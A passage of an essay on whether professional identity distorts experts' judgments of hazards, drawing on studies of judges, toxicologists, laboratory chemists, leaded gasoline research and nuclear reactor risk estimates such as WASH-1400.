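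In the first case, people had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve near the Mexican border, where the law forbids depositing junk or debris. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people entering the country illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers building a border fence who had left it for themselves to drink, though the law applies equally to both groups of workers.

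In the second case, a police officer had leaked confidential information but claimed not to know that this was a crime. The participants decided whether that ignorance was a defence. In one version, the officer warned a centre that provides information on abortion that a job applicant belonged to an anti-abortion group. In the other, the officer warned a religious centre that counsels women against abortion about an applicant from the opposite side.

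Members of the public decided largely according to who the defendants were. Among hierarchical individualists, 77 percent found that the aid workers had broken the law, but only 41 percent found that the construction workers had. Among egalitarian communitarians, the figures were 52 and 74 percent. Most judges and lawyers gave the same answer in both versions of each case, finding that the water containers were not junk and that the officer had committed the crime.

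The researchers then estimated how many percentage points more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their outlook than when it didn't. A positive number means identity influenced the decision as the theory predicts. The ± figures are 95 percent margins.

| | Water containers | Leaked information | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 ± 9 | 16 ± 9 | 22 ± 6 |
| Law students | 8 ± 20 | 15 ± 18 | 12 ± 14 |
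| Lawyers | −1 ± 22 | 5 ± 19 | 2 ± 14 |
| Judges | −6 ± 20 | −5 ± 14 | −5 ± 12 |

When the same participants rated a list of dangers to society, the judges and lawyers were divided by outlook on climate change and marijuana legalization much as the public was. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues concluded that professional training protects people from identity-protective cognition, but only when they are doing the work they trained for. Their explanation draws on the political scientist Howard Margolis, who thought that expert judgment is largely pattern recognition. On this account, years of cases teach lawyers to focus on the features of a dispute that matter.

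The experiment gives stronger evidence against a large effect of identity on judges than against a small one. The results were 20 times as likely under no effect as under a 10-point shift in judges' decisions, but less than three times as likely under no effect as under a 5-point shift. For lawyers, the data could not distinguish no effect from a 5-point effect.

The evidence that judges are biased outside the law is also weaker than the evidence that they are unbiased within it. In the legal cases, the researchers randomly varied whom the verdict would help. On climate change and marijuana, they found only that judges' ratings correlated with their outlook, as in the 2007 survey. That correlation may not reflect bias, since judges who disagree about the climate may have read different things about it.

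It is not clear how much of the protection comes from long experience. In three experiments in *The Psychology of Legal Decision Making*, Pryor (2016) asked some lay people and law students to think "like a judge". They relied less on their own political preferences than the control groups did, so the role alone seemed to help. But the members of the public in Kahan's experiment also imagined they were judges, and their outlooks still influenced them. In a further experiment by Pryor, an irrelevant unpleasant image influenced people in the judge's role as much as it influenced others.

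Kahan and Hoffman's team suggest that climate scientists and other risk experts are probably protected in the same way, but say that only a study of those experts could settle it. This step calls for caution because Margolis's account depends on experts learning from their successes and failures, and specialists get little of that feedback on many hazards. Also, the forensic experts in the experiment by Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues were working in their own field, yet their scores still varied with the side they thought had hired them.

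More importantly, the experiment varied political identity, and neither case touched the reputation of judges. A ruling on water containers, for example, doesn't make the judiciary look better or worse. A test equivalent to asking a chemist about a carcinogenic solvent would give some judges evidence that judges sentence unfairly and give others the same evidence about prosecutors. The result shows that professionals can keep their politics out of their work, but the experiment did not test whether they can also set aside their feelings about their own profession.

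### Does skill make the bias worse?

Kahan had reason to expect the judges to do badly. He, Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic had reported that the people who are best with numbers are also the most biased when the numbers bear on a political question. They called this motivated numeracy. It would be a problem for technical professions, whose members are chosen for their skill with numbers.

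The experiment used a table that misleads at first glance. Suppose that 300 patients used a skin cream and 225 got better, while 125 patients did not use it and 105 got better. The rest got worse. The cream seems to do harm, because 75 percent of users improved, compared with 84 percent of non-users. But it can look effective, because most users improved and they outnumber the non-users who improved. Kahan's team showed figures like these to some people as results about a skin cream and to others as results about gun control. More numerate people were better at interpreting the skin cream table. On gun control, they disagreed along political lines more than less numerate people did, apparently because they did the harder calculation mainly when the obvious answer went against their side.

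Other researchers have mostly failed to find that numerate people read data with more bias. Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found a general bias but did not find that it was stronger in numerate people. However, a guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project (2017) used their paper as an example of how replication can go wrong in practice. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave 746 Western Europeans a version of the task about immigration policy. They also found a bias, but the disagreement was no greater among the highly numerate. In a Swedish version about immigration and crime, Lind and colleagues found that numeracy reduced the bias.

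Persson and colleagues then ran a large replication with a plan registered in advance, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), and did not reproduce the effect. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) designed a study to meet objections to the earlier replications and also found no effect. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists several of these failed replications and calls the science "hardly settled".

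The failures make it doubtful that skill increases bias, but several of the same studies still support the simpler claim that people tend to misread data that go against their politics. The size of this bias seems to depend on the task. Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023) found in *Motivated Numeracy* that it dropped significantly when they simplified the numerical problem. Evidence about a new hazard is usually ambiguous, so this finding gives some reason to expect more bias about new hazards than in settled fields.

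If numeracy does not make people more partisan, as the failed replications suggest, there is one less reason to think that engineers are better than others at explaining away evidence of harm. But the studies tested the general public on political questions, so they don't show that engineers are any better at accepting it.

### Different starting points

A more basic objection is that people can disagree about evidence for reasons unrelated to motive. Kahan imagines three Democrats and three Republicans who read a study on human-caused climate change. All six agree that the findings are three times as likely if humans are responsible as if they are not. Two of the Republicans do not change their estimates because they have seen the study before and already taken it into account.

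Before the experiment, the three Democrats put the probability that humans are responsible at 67, 91 and 33 percent, and the three Republicans put it at 1, 9 and 67 percent. Afterwards the Democrats' average rose from 64 to 81 percent while the Republicans' stayed at 26, so the gap grew from 38 points to 55. Nobody in the example gave the study less weight than it deserved, though someone who saw only these averages might conclude that the Republicans had refused to listen.

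Some of the best-known evidence is open to a version of this objection. A viewer who knows which movement the protesters in a film belong to, and already believes that movement is more or less aggressive than the other, may use that belief to interpret an unclear scene without any wish to protect a group. The water-container case is stronger in this respect, because beliefs about aid workers have no bearing on whether a container is junk.

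Kahan's best reply is an experiment that changed what was at stake for participants but kept the evidence the same. People who favour free markets tend to doubt that humans are warming the climate, perhaps because the usual remedy is more regulation. In a 2015 study, Kahan and colleagues told some participants about geoengineering, a technological remedy that might make limits on emissions unnecessary. Market supporters then rated the evidence for global warming as much stronger. People who distrust markets rated it as weaker than did those who read that emission limits should be tighter. A remedy has no bearing on whether the problem exists, so people's earlier beliefs about the climate don't easily explain the change.

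The objection is harder to answer for experts, because they have more prior beliefs and better grounds for them. A chemist who has worked with a solvent for twenty years without seeing anyone fall ill has a reason to doubt the first paper that calls it dangerous. It also makes sense to check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one. Jonathan Koehler's *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993) described an "agreement effect" in which scientists rate evidence more highly when it agrees with their existing beliefs. We cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the effect comes from loyalty or ordinary caution.

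Repeated evidence helps to distinguish honest scepticism from bias. Suppose a chemist starts at odds of 1 to 100 that a solvent causes cancer, and each of a series of independent studies should triple those odds. After four studies the odds are 81 to 100, and after five they are 243 to 100, so an honest sceptic should accept after the fifth study that the solvent probably causes cancer. A chemist who is still unmoved after ten either thinks that the studies all share a flaw, which is sometimes true, or is resisting for reasons unrelated to the data.

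### Engineers and gamers

Lianne Lefsrud and Renate Meyer's *Science or Science Fiction?* (2012) comes closer to the case of a profession facing evidence against itself. They surveyed engineers and geoscientists in Alberta, the centre of Canada's oil industry, about climate change. Some respondents accepted that humans were causing the problem and wanted regulation, while others attributed the warming to nature or doubted the science. Respondents with opposing views presented themselves as the real experts.

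This suggests that people use their professional standing to support whatever view they hold, which fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory, in which a profession has one position and members defend it. The survey also cannot separate the effect of professional identity from the effects of money and training. Many Alberta engineers and geoscientists depend on oil for their living. Geoscientists also study natural changes in climate over millions of years, which may incline them to see the present warming as another natural change.

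Video game players are a useful comparison because money is not involved. Peter Nauroth and colleagues, in work that includes *Gamers against Science* (2014), found that the more strongly people identified as gamers, the more they discredited research that found violent games harmful. Unlike in the judges experiment, the evidence concerned the activity that defines the group, so it threatened the group much as evidence about a solvent might threaten chemists.

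But committed gamers have also played for thousands of hours without becoming violent, and know many others who have, so they start with a stronger belief that the research is wrong. Some of their scepticism may be justified, since researchers disagree about violent games. Gamers also have no professional training in judging such studies. If Kahan and Hoffman's team are right about what training does, toxicologists reading a toxicology paper should be less susceptible than gamers reading psychology, but engineers reading the toxicology paper might be just as susceptible as the gamers.

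It is plausible that professional identity distorts how specialists read evidence of harm, but the evidence for this is weak. The evidence that ordinary people read political facts in a partisan way is considerably better, although critics have shown that some of it can be explained without partisan bias. The one large experiment on professionals found no sign of political bias in their own work, which counts somewhat against the idea that professional identity distorts their judgment. Nanotechnology specialists' views followed their scientific background, but either loyalty to a discipline or knowledge of it would produce that pattern.

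A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give chemists and physicists the same report of a cancer cluster and randomly vary whether the source it names is a chemical plant or a physics laboratory. They would need to ask participants beforehand how likely each kind of accident is, to account for prior beliefs, and to include people with no money at stake. If chemists found more flaws in the report when it named the chemical plant, and physicists when it named the laboratory, professional identity would be the most likely explanation. The result would matter to anyone who wants to warn a profession without seeming to accuse it, including people warning AI researchers about AI.

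## How do chemists judge chemical and laboratory hazards?

Toxicologists, who study how chemicals harm living things, work for chemical manufacturers, universities and governments. Surveys comparing these groups come close to showing whether an employer affects how a specialist reads evidence of harm. Slovic and his colleagues ran several from 1988 onwards. The first, reported in *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992), compared 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology with 262 members of the public in Portland, Oregon.

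Toxicologists and the public disagreed most clearly about dose. Any substance is poisonous in a large enough amount, and a tiny amount of a carcinogen (a substance that can cause cancer) may add almost nothing to a person's risk. The public tended to think of chemicals as either safe or dangerous. In a shorter account of the study, also titled *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic reported that fewer than half of the Portland sample recognized that exposure to a carcinogen does not make someone likely to get cancer. Thirty percent of the public did not agree that a lifetime cancer risk of one in ten million was too small to worry about. In a country of 250 million people, that risk would cause 25 cancers over a lifetime.

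Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues found the gap again in Canada when they compared 150 toxicologists with 1,506 members of the public in *Intuitive Toxicology II*. For 36 of 38 hazards, the public was more likely than the toxicologists to say "high risk". The toxicologists still rated smoking and car accidents very high, and about 30 percent said they tried hard to avoid chemicals in daily life. The toxicologists were right about dose, so knowledge explains that part of the gap well.

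### Do animal tests predict human cancer?

Expert knowledge settles much less about animal tests, toxicologists' main tool. To find out whether a chemical causes cancer, laboratories typically give rats and mice large doses for two years and look for tumours. The Canadian survey included the statements that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, and that if a study finds evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans.

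Among the Canadian public, 60 percent agreed with the general statement and 82 percent with the one about cancer. Among the toxicologists, 66 percent agreed with the general statement and only 51 percent with the one about cancer. American toxicologists had been more doubtful of the cancer statement, with 41 percent agreeing and 58 percent disagreeing, according to *Advancing the One Health Framework in EU Plant Protection Product Regulation*, a review of pesticide regulation.

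Toxicologists can reasonably trust an animal test less when it finds cancer than when it doesn't. A rat that stays healthy on an enormous dose is fairly reassuring, but tumours at that dose may come from tissue damage that a small dose would never cause. In a British survey of 312 toxicologists, 86 percent thought animal cancer studies overstate human risk for this sort of reason (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996, *Evaluating Chemical Risks*).

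This reason applies equally to toxicologists in every job, but those in industry were the most sceptical of positive results. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each statement.

| | Universities | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 49 | 53 | 22 |
| Canada: animals predict human reactions | 72 | 68 | 68 |
| Canada: cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 58 | 56 | 42 |
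| Britain: animals predict human reactions | 37 | 50 | 52 |
| Britain: cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 39 | 35 | 30 |

In Canada, the three groups trusted animal tests about equally until a test found cancer, when trust fell by 26 points in industry and by 12 or 13 in the other two groups. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, because positive results cost manufacturers money. But the Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 people each, so chance could produce a 16-point gap between industry and universities. The groups ranked in the same order in all three countries, which is more persuasive than any one survey, although the gap ranged from 27 points in the United States to 10 in Britain.

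Toxicologists also disagreed about the same evidence. Slovic's team gave the Canadians a table summarizing four real studies of an unnamed chemical, with the official definitions of each level of evidence. Only eight people matched a government panel's conclusions on all four studies. Those who saw stronger evidence of cancer in the table also tended to see more risk to society in nuclear power plants. The table of rodent tumours contained no information about reactors, so people's general outlook probably affected how they read it, though the link was modest.

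### Does the job change the toxicologist?

Neil and colleagues called the difference between employers an "affiliation bias", but the later papers warned that the effect of employer was hard to separate from the effects of sex and experience. In Britain, women made up 38 percent of university toxicologists and 23 percent of those in industry, and women gave higher risk ratings than men for 27 of 29 hazards.

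The share of women can't explain much of the gap between university and industry toxicologists. Even if women were 30 percentage points more likely than men to call a hazard a moderate or high risk, a share of women 15 points higher would raise the university figure by less than 5 points. On six hazards, the university figure was more than 15 points above the industry figure.

Those six hazards were alcohol, suntanning, nuclear reactors, workplace chemical pollution, prescription drugs and non-prescription drugs. A toxicologist protecting an employer's products would have reason to play down drugs and workplace pollution, but little reason to play down suntanning or reactors. Lower ratings across such a mixed list look more like a selection effect, meaning that people brought a general outlook to the job. The gap on the cancer statement looks more like an influence of the job itself, though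 both effects could be present.

*Judgments of Chemical Risks* (Mertz, Slovic and Purchase, 1998) reports a survey of 19 senior managers at a large British chemical company. The managers rated chemical risks lower than British toxicologists did, and far lower than the Canadian public. Their views resembled those of toxicologists in industry and government and differed from those of university toxicologists. Government toxicologists have no product to sell, so the pattern is harder to explain by financial interest alone. They and the managers may share practical experience of deciding what to do about a risk, which university toxicologists had less of. However, 19 people from one company are weak evidence, and none of these surveys followed toxicologists who changed employers.

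In a larger American survey, STATS's *Toxicologists' Opinions on Chemical Risk* (2009), 937 members of the Society of Toxicology rated how organizations portray chemical risk. Among those who gave a rating, 96 percent thought Greenpeace overstated the risk, while 57 percent thought the chemical industry's trade association understated it. Almost half also thought the media paid too little attention to studies by private-sector scientists.

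Only 3 percent of the toxicologists surveyed rated Teflon a high risk, and PFOA, a chemical then used in making it, also ranked near the bottom of the list. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified PFOA as carcinogenic to humans. The agency classifies hazard, whereas the survey asked about risk at current exposures, so the classification doesn't prove the toxicologists wrong. But it does show that a large majority of specialists can be unconcerned about a substance that later gets a much worse reputation.

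### How safe do chemists feel at the bench?

Chemists in a laboratory are judging a danger to themselves, so they have every reason to get it right. In the summer of 2012, more than 2,360 scientists in several countries answered a questionnaire on laboratory safety, and 86 percent said their laboratory was a safe place to work. Lab Manager's *Lab Safety Practices Fall Short of Perceived Safety* (2013) reports some of their other answers:

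- 64 percent said people worked alone in their laboratory several times a week.
- 54 percent did not wear a lab coat at all times.
- 40 percent had received no safety training on specific hazards.
- 30 percent had known of at least one major injury in their laboratory at some point in their career.

Nature, whose publisher helped run the survey, reported that just under half of respondents had been injured, with causes ranging from animal bites to inhaled chemicals.

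BioRAFT, another of the organizers, concluded that scientists think they are safe when they are not. BioRAFT sells laboratory safety software, so it had an interest in that conclusion. The figures don't quite establish it, because someone who has known of one serious injury in twenty years could reasonably call a laboratory safe.

The difference between ranks is better evidence that some people were misjudging the danger. Among senior researchers, 94 percent thought their laboratories had appropriate safety measures, compared with 69 percent of junior researchers. Evans points out in *Just how safe is working in a laboratory?* that senior researchers are responsible for safety but junior researchers spend more time in the laboratory. The difference fits Sjöberg's claim that people see less risk in hazards they are responsible for managing, and MacKenzie's idea that confidence is highest among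 people slightly removed from the work. But the two groups may not have come from the same laboratories, and junior researchers may not know about every precaution.

Chemists were less confident than other scientists. About 60 percent thought their laboratory's safety could improve, against 50 percent across all fields.

Imke Schroeder and colleagues compared universities, government and industry. According to *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015), researchers in private companies complied significantly more with rules on lab coats and eye protection. University and government researchers were more likely to wear protective equipment if they believed their work was dangerous.

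Toxicologists in industry see less danger in chemicals, yet people in industrial laboratories take more precautions. These findings concern different people and different hazards, but they suggest that a strong risk norm can make up for low risk perception. A chemist's own view of the danger matters less in a company that insists on goggles than in a university, where rules are looser.

In 2013, executives from Dow, DuPont and Corning claimed that official American statistics showed researchers were 11 times more likely to be hurt in academic laboratories than in industrial ones. They were praising their own companies, and the comparison is rough. American workplace safety law covers employees, so the official count leaves out many injured students, which would make universities look safer than they are.

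### The death of Sheri Sangji

On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano (Sheri) Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was transferring tert-butyllithium, a liquid that catches fire on contact with air. The syringe came apart, the liquid ignited, and her clothes caught fire. She was not wearing a lab coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later.

State investigators blamed inadequate training. Prosecutors then brought criminal charges against the university's governing board and against Patrick Harran, the chemist who ran the laboratory. The university settled in July 2012. It accepted responsibility for the conditions in the laboratory and agreed to a monitored safety programme, with fines of up to $500,000 if it failed to comply. In 2014 Harran avoided a trial by agreeing with prosecutors to do community service and pay $10,000 to a burn centre.

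Sangji's death is hard to explain as a mistake about the hazard, because chemists have long known that tert-butyllithium burns in air, and it is sold with a warning. Yet this knowledge did not ensure that a new assistant had the training and clothing to handle it. The National Academies' *Safe Science* (2014) discusses pressure to produce results and the academic hierarchy as influences on safety in university laboratories. Both could make it less likely that new researchers are properly prepared. For example, a junior researcher may find it hard to tell a professor that an experiment needs another week of preparation.

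Harry Elston, who edits a journal on chemical safety, told Evans that the criminal charges got academics' attention more than the accidents did. He may be right, but more than a decade after Sangji's death nobody had gathered the data needed to tell whether attitudes and behaviour had changed. Individual universities, such as the University of Maryland (2021), have surveyed their own researchers, but a single survey of one campus can't show a trend. There was also little research on what causes accidents and which kinds of training prevent them.

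### Leaded gasoline and the burden of proof

Unlike a fire, a slow poison can go unnoticed for decades. After Yandell Henderson refused to study tetraethyl lead on General Motors' terms, the company turned to Robert Kehoe, a young medical researcher at the University of Cincinnati who was more willing. Kehoe became medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, and ran a university laboratory funded by Ethyl, General Motors and du Pont. For about forty years, he and his staff did most of the research on lead in the human body.

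In May 1925, at a conference called by the Surgeon General, Kehoe said the industry would stop selling leaded gasoline if anyone could show that it endangered the public. Until then, he argued, nobody should give up a useful product because of mere opinions. This rule sets a standard of evidence, but it also puts the risk on the people breathing the exhaust, because sales continue while the question is open. It also gives the industry little reason to look hard for harm, and in this case few others had the money to look.

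In the 1930s Kehoe measured lead in Mexican villagers who lived far from car traffic and found it in their bodies too. He concluded that people had always absorbed lead, that a healthy body excretes it, and that it does no harm below a threshold of about 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood. Most Americans were well below the threshold, so by his rule there was no danger to act on.

The villagers were a poor comparison group because they were exposed to lead from other sources, including the glaze on their pottery. Kehoe mistook typical lead levels for natural ones. He could have made this mistake honestly, but a laboratory with other sponsors might have questioned the comparison sooner.

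Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to study lead pollution while measuring the age of the Earth. The method depended on traces of lead in rocks and meteorites, and lead from the air, the plumbing and people's skin kept contaminating the samples. Patterson built an exceptionally clean laboratory to keep it out. In 1965 he used such measurements to estimate that the average American carried about 100 times as much lead as people naturally would. He and his colleagues later found that lead in Greenland's snow had risen steeply since about 1940, a period when gasoline was a major source.

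Kehoe reviewed Patterson's 1965 paper before publication. He thought its biology was naive but recommended publishing it, which would be surprising if he were trying to hide the truth. He seems to have believed that other specialists would refute it. Patterson, who had no medical training and no career in lead toxicology to defend, lost research funding from the oil industry soon afterwards.

Patterson had shown that people were contaminated with lead, but not that it was harming them. Evidence of harm came from others, notably the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman, who reported in 1979 that children with more lead in their baby teeth did worse on intelligence tests, even though none had symptoms of poisoning. By then the United States had begun to cut the lead in gasoline, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans'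 blood fell by more than a third. The cuts should have made little difference if most of that lead had been natural.

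## How do nuclear engineers judge reactor and waste hazards?

Researchers could detect the harm from lead once they measured it in enough people, but serious reactor accidents are so rare that most nuclear engineers will never see one. They have to judge the danger from calculations, the daily running of their plants and their colleagues' opinions.

Lennart Sjöberg and Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg questioned 236 employees in ten occupational groups at two Swedish nuclear power plants. The employees generally rated the radiation risk of their jobs as about average compared with other risks. Most were satisfied with safety at work, but temporary workers from outside contractors were often less satisfied. Employees who knew less about radiation rated its risk higher, but generally anxious employees did not. Those who included the consequences of an accident in their definition of risk also gave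 higher ratings, much like the engineers who judged the imaginary factories by their worst case.

Training may have calmed exaggerated fears, but a selection effect is also possible. In *Risk perception and credibility*, Sjöberg cites a study in which he and Drottz-Sjöberg found strong differences between high-school students on different lines of study, before any of them had worked in a plant.

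Loyalty to an employer could also matter. In *Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel*, 428 employees of a nuclear plant thought a serious accident was less likely than the general public did. A further analysis, *Perceived Nuclear Risk, Organizational Commitment, and Appraisals of Management* (1995), showed that employees who trusted top management more also thought the plant was safer. Workers can see how well their managers run the plant, and a well-run plant probably is safer, so their view may be accurate, though it could also be wishful thinking.

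### Physicists, biologists and nuclear waste

In *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993), Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented, a moral view that knowledge of radiation cannot settle.

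Regardless of their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked for federal organizations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants. The federal government produced much of the waste, so this pattern looks similar to the one among toxicologists and is just as hard to interpret.

The scientists belonged to the American Association for the Advancement of Science and lived in Colorado or New Mexico, where the federal government has large nuclear facilities. In *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues asked four other groups the same questions. Sandia National Laboratories, a federal nuclear laboratory, paid for the work. The table shows the percentage of each group who saw "extreme" or "a lot of" risk.

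| | Producing nuclear energy | Temporary waste storage | Waste transport | Permanent storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 52 | 59 | 65 | 56 |
| Sierra Club (environmentalists) | 69 | 67 | 71 | 69 |
| Business associations | 29 | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| State legislators | 28 | 36 | 27 | 27 |
| Scientists | 26 | 31 | 28 | 25 |

The scientists worried about half as much as the public, but business people and legislators gave nearly the same answers as the scientists, and few of them can have known much radiation biology. Education, income, sex or general trust in institutions might explain all three groups' answers. Scientific knowledge may still explain the scientists' ratings, but the survey shows that people can reach similar ratings without it.

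### Adding up the ways to melt a core

Nuclear engineers most want to prevent a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts and radioactive material may escape. Before one had happened in a commercial reactor, they had to estimate its likelihood without data from such an accident. In 1957, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a loss of cooling water combined with failed safety systems could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year. It admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude".

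*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) recounts how, in 1966, General Electric calculated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. The company reasoned that a catastrophe required three major subsystems to fail, and that each would fail once in a hundred years. Multiplying the three probabilities gives one in a million per year, provided that the failure of one subsystem never makes the failure of another more likely.

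Probabilistic risk assessment is a much more detailed version of this reasoning. It estimates the chance of an accident by multiplying and adding the failure chances of a system's parts. The best-known early example is the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the three-year project. His team worked roughly like this:

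1. They picked an initial failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimated how often it would happen.
2. They drew an event tree, which branches forward in time. At each branch a safety system either works or fails, and some of the paths end in a core melt.
3. For each safety system they drew a fault tree, which runs backwards from the system's failure to the broken parts, operator errors and maintenance mistakes that could cause it.
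4. They multiplied the chances along each path and added up the paths that ended in a melt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Emergency cooling then fails if the power fails, which has a 1 in 400 chance, or if two pumps both fail. Each pump has a 1 in 20 chance of failing, so the chance that both fail is 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 400. Adding the two gives a 1 in 200 chance that cooling fails, so this path leads to a melt once in 200,000 reactor-years. Ten paths like it would together lead to a melt once in 20,000 reactor-years.

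Rasmussen's team reached the same answer for a real reactor, a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt each year. With the 100 reactors expected in the United States by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melt somewhere each year. The team said its accident probabilities could be off by a factor of five either way, which would put the chance for one reactor between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000.

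Such a calculation can be wrong if it leaves out a shared cause of failure. In the invented example, if one pump failure in ten came from something that disabled both pumps, such as a flood in the room they share, the pumps would fail together nearly three times as often. An analyst who overlooked the flood could not find the error by checking the arithmetic.

### Why the Lewis review distrusted the error bars

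The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history of the project, reports that some officials had wanted the calculation to prove that reactors were safe. According to the project's executive summary, a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people was as likely as a meteor striking a populated area. The team acknowledged that nobody could prove its list of possible accidents complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one.

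After heavy criticism of the study, the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including both past critics and past defenders of it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but were certain that Rasmussen's team had "greatly understated" the error bounds. Data on many components were thin, the team had no good way to estimate failures with a common cause, and some of the statistics were wrong. The team had also examined only two reactors and applied the results to 98 others.

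The reviewers' most striking example concerned control rods, which engineers insert into a reactor to stop the chain reaction. Rasmussen's team needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail, and knew that a single rod failed about once in 10,000 tries. If the rods failed independently, the chance would be one in a trillion. If all three failed in one of every hundred cases where a single rod failed, it would be one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two, which is one in a billion. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher, and the team had no evidence for preferring either kind of average.

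Some errors understated the risk, but others probably overstated it, because Rasmussen's team had given little credit to operators' ability to improvise and had often used the cautious assumptions that regulators prefer. Lewis's group recommended using the method more widely, although one member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could show with much confidence that core melts were very unlikely. The NRC accepted much of the criticism and withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary.

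Lewis's group also saw a defensive attitude toward critics among some of the regulator's staff, amounting at worst to a "siege mentality", and a "stubborn defense" of the control-rod calculation. Identity-protective cognition would predict this sort of behaviour. The reviewers also offered the kinder explanation that people under both rational and irrational attack find it hard to tell the two apart.

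The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the electricity industry and so has a stake in reactors, compared the Lewis review with its own assessments of the same study and was more confident that reactors were safe. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's results were "most likely quite pessimistic" and could be too optimistic by at most a factor of four.

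In March 1979, six months after the Lewis review, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the core melted. The accident supported one of the less publicized results of Rasmussen's study, which had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk. This ranking of dangers was more useful than the study's famous risk estimate, but Lewis's group had complained that the regulator was not acting on it.

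### Counting melted cores

According to the International Atomic Energy Agency figures that Raju uses, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years by the end of 2012. The total was about 3 percent lower at the end of 2011, the year of the Fukushima disaster. At one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of melts by the end of 2012 was 0.76, but the actual number depends on what one counts.

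| Accidents counted | Melts | One melt per | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima as one event | 3 | 5,082 reactor-years | 3.9 |
| The same, with Fukushima as three | 5 | 3,049 reactor-years | 6.6 |
| Raju's wider list, Fukushima as one event | 6 | 2,541 reactor-years | 7.9 |
| Raju's wider list, Fukushima as three | 8 | 1,906 reactor-years | 10.5 |

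The wider list adds two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. Only the first count is within the factor of five that Rasmussen's team allowed. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, the industry's account, also counts Fukushima once, and lists three significant accidents in more than 20,000 reactor-years so far.

Raju argues that three is the correct count for Fukushima because each of the three reactors also contributes its years of operation to the total. That is the right count for calculating melted cores per reactor-year. But one tsunami caused all three melts, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence about how often accidents happen. If the 1975 estimate were correct and melts were independent, the chance of three or more would be about 4 percent, and the chance of five or more about 0.1 percent. The 4 percent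 figure is some evidence against the estimate, but the 0.1 percent figure greatly overstates the case because the five melts were not independent.

Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, add that so few events cannot support broad conclusions. The reactors also differed. Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors, whereas Chernobyl was a Soviet design with graphite in its core. The Fukushima reactors were of a type the team had covered, but they stood on a coast exposed to large tsunamis. Three Mile Island is therefore the only melt in the table that happened in the country and at the kind of plant the estimate was for.

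The Fukushima disaster is better evidence about how engineers calculate accident risk than about the estimate they reach. The tsunami disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup generators. Raju calculates that if each generator had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, 12 would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years. Sornette and colleagues point out that standard risk models also treated each reactor separately, so they did not account for a wave that struck several at once. At the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant, one outside power line survived and the operators prevented a meltdown.

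Near misses provide more data than core melts do. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018), Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues estimated the probability that each recorded incident would have damaged a core, then added up the probabilities. They concluded that the risk at American reactors was very high before Three Mile Island and then fell about a hundredfold. They cite an NRC estimate for 1969 to 1979 of 2.3 core melts per 1,000 reactor-years, 46 times the 1975 figure. Their estimate for recent American reactors is below 1 per 10,000 reactor-years and perhaps as low as 1 per 100,000.

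If the researchers are right, Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 was much too low for the reactors of its time but is about right for today's. One of the researchers works at a Swiss nuclear plant, and the method uses probabilities from the same kind of risk model that it is meant to check. The NRC's models of this kind did not capture 30 percent of the significant near misses in the United States between 2000 and 2010.

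### The safety myth

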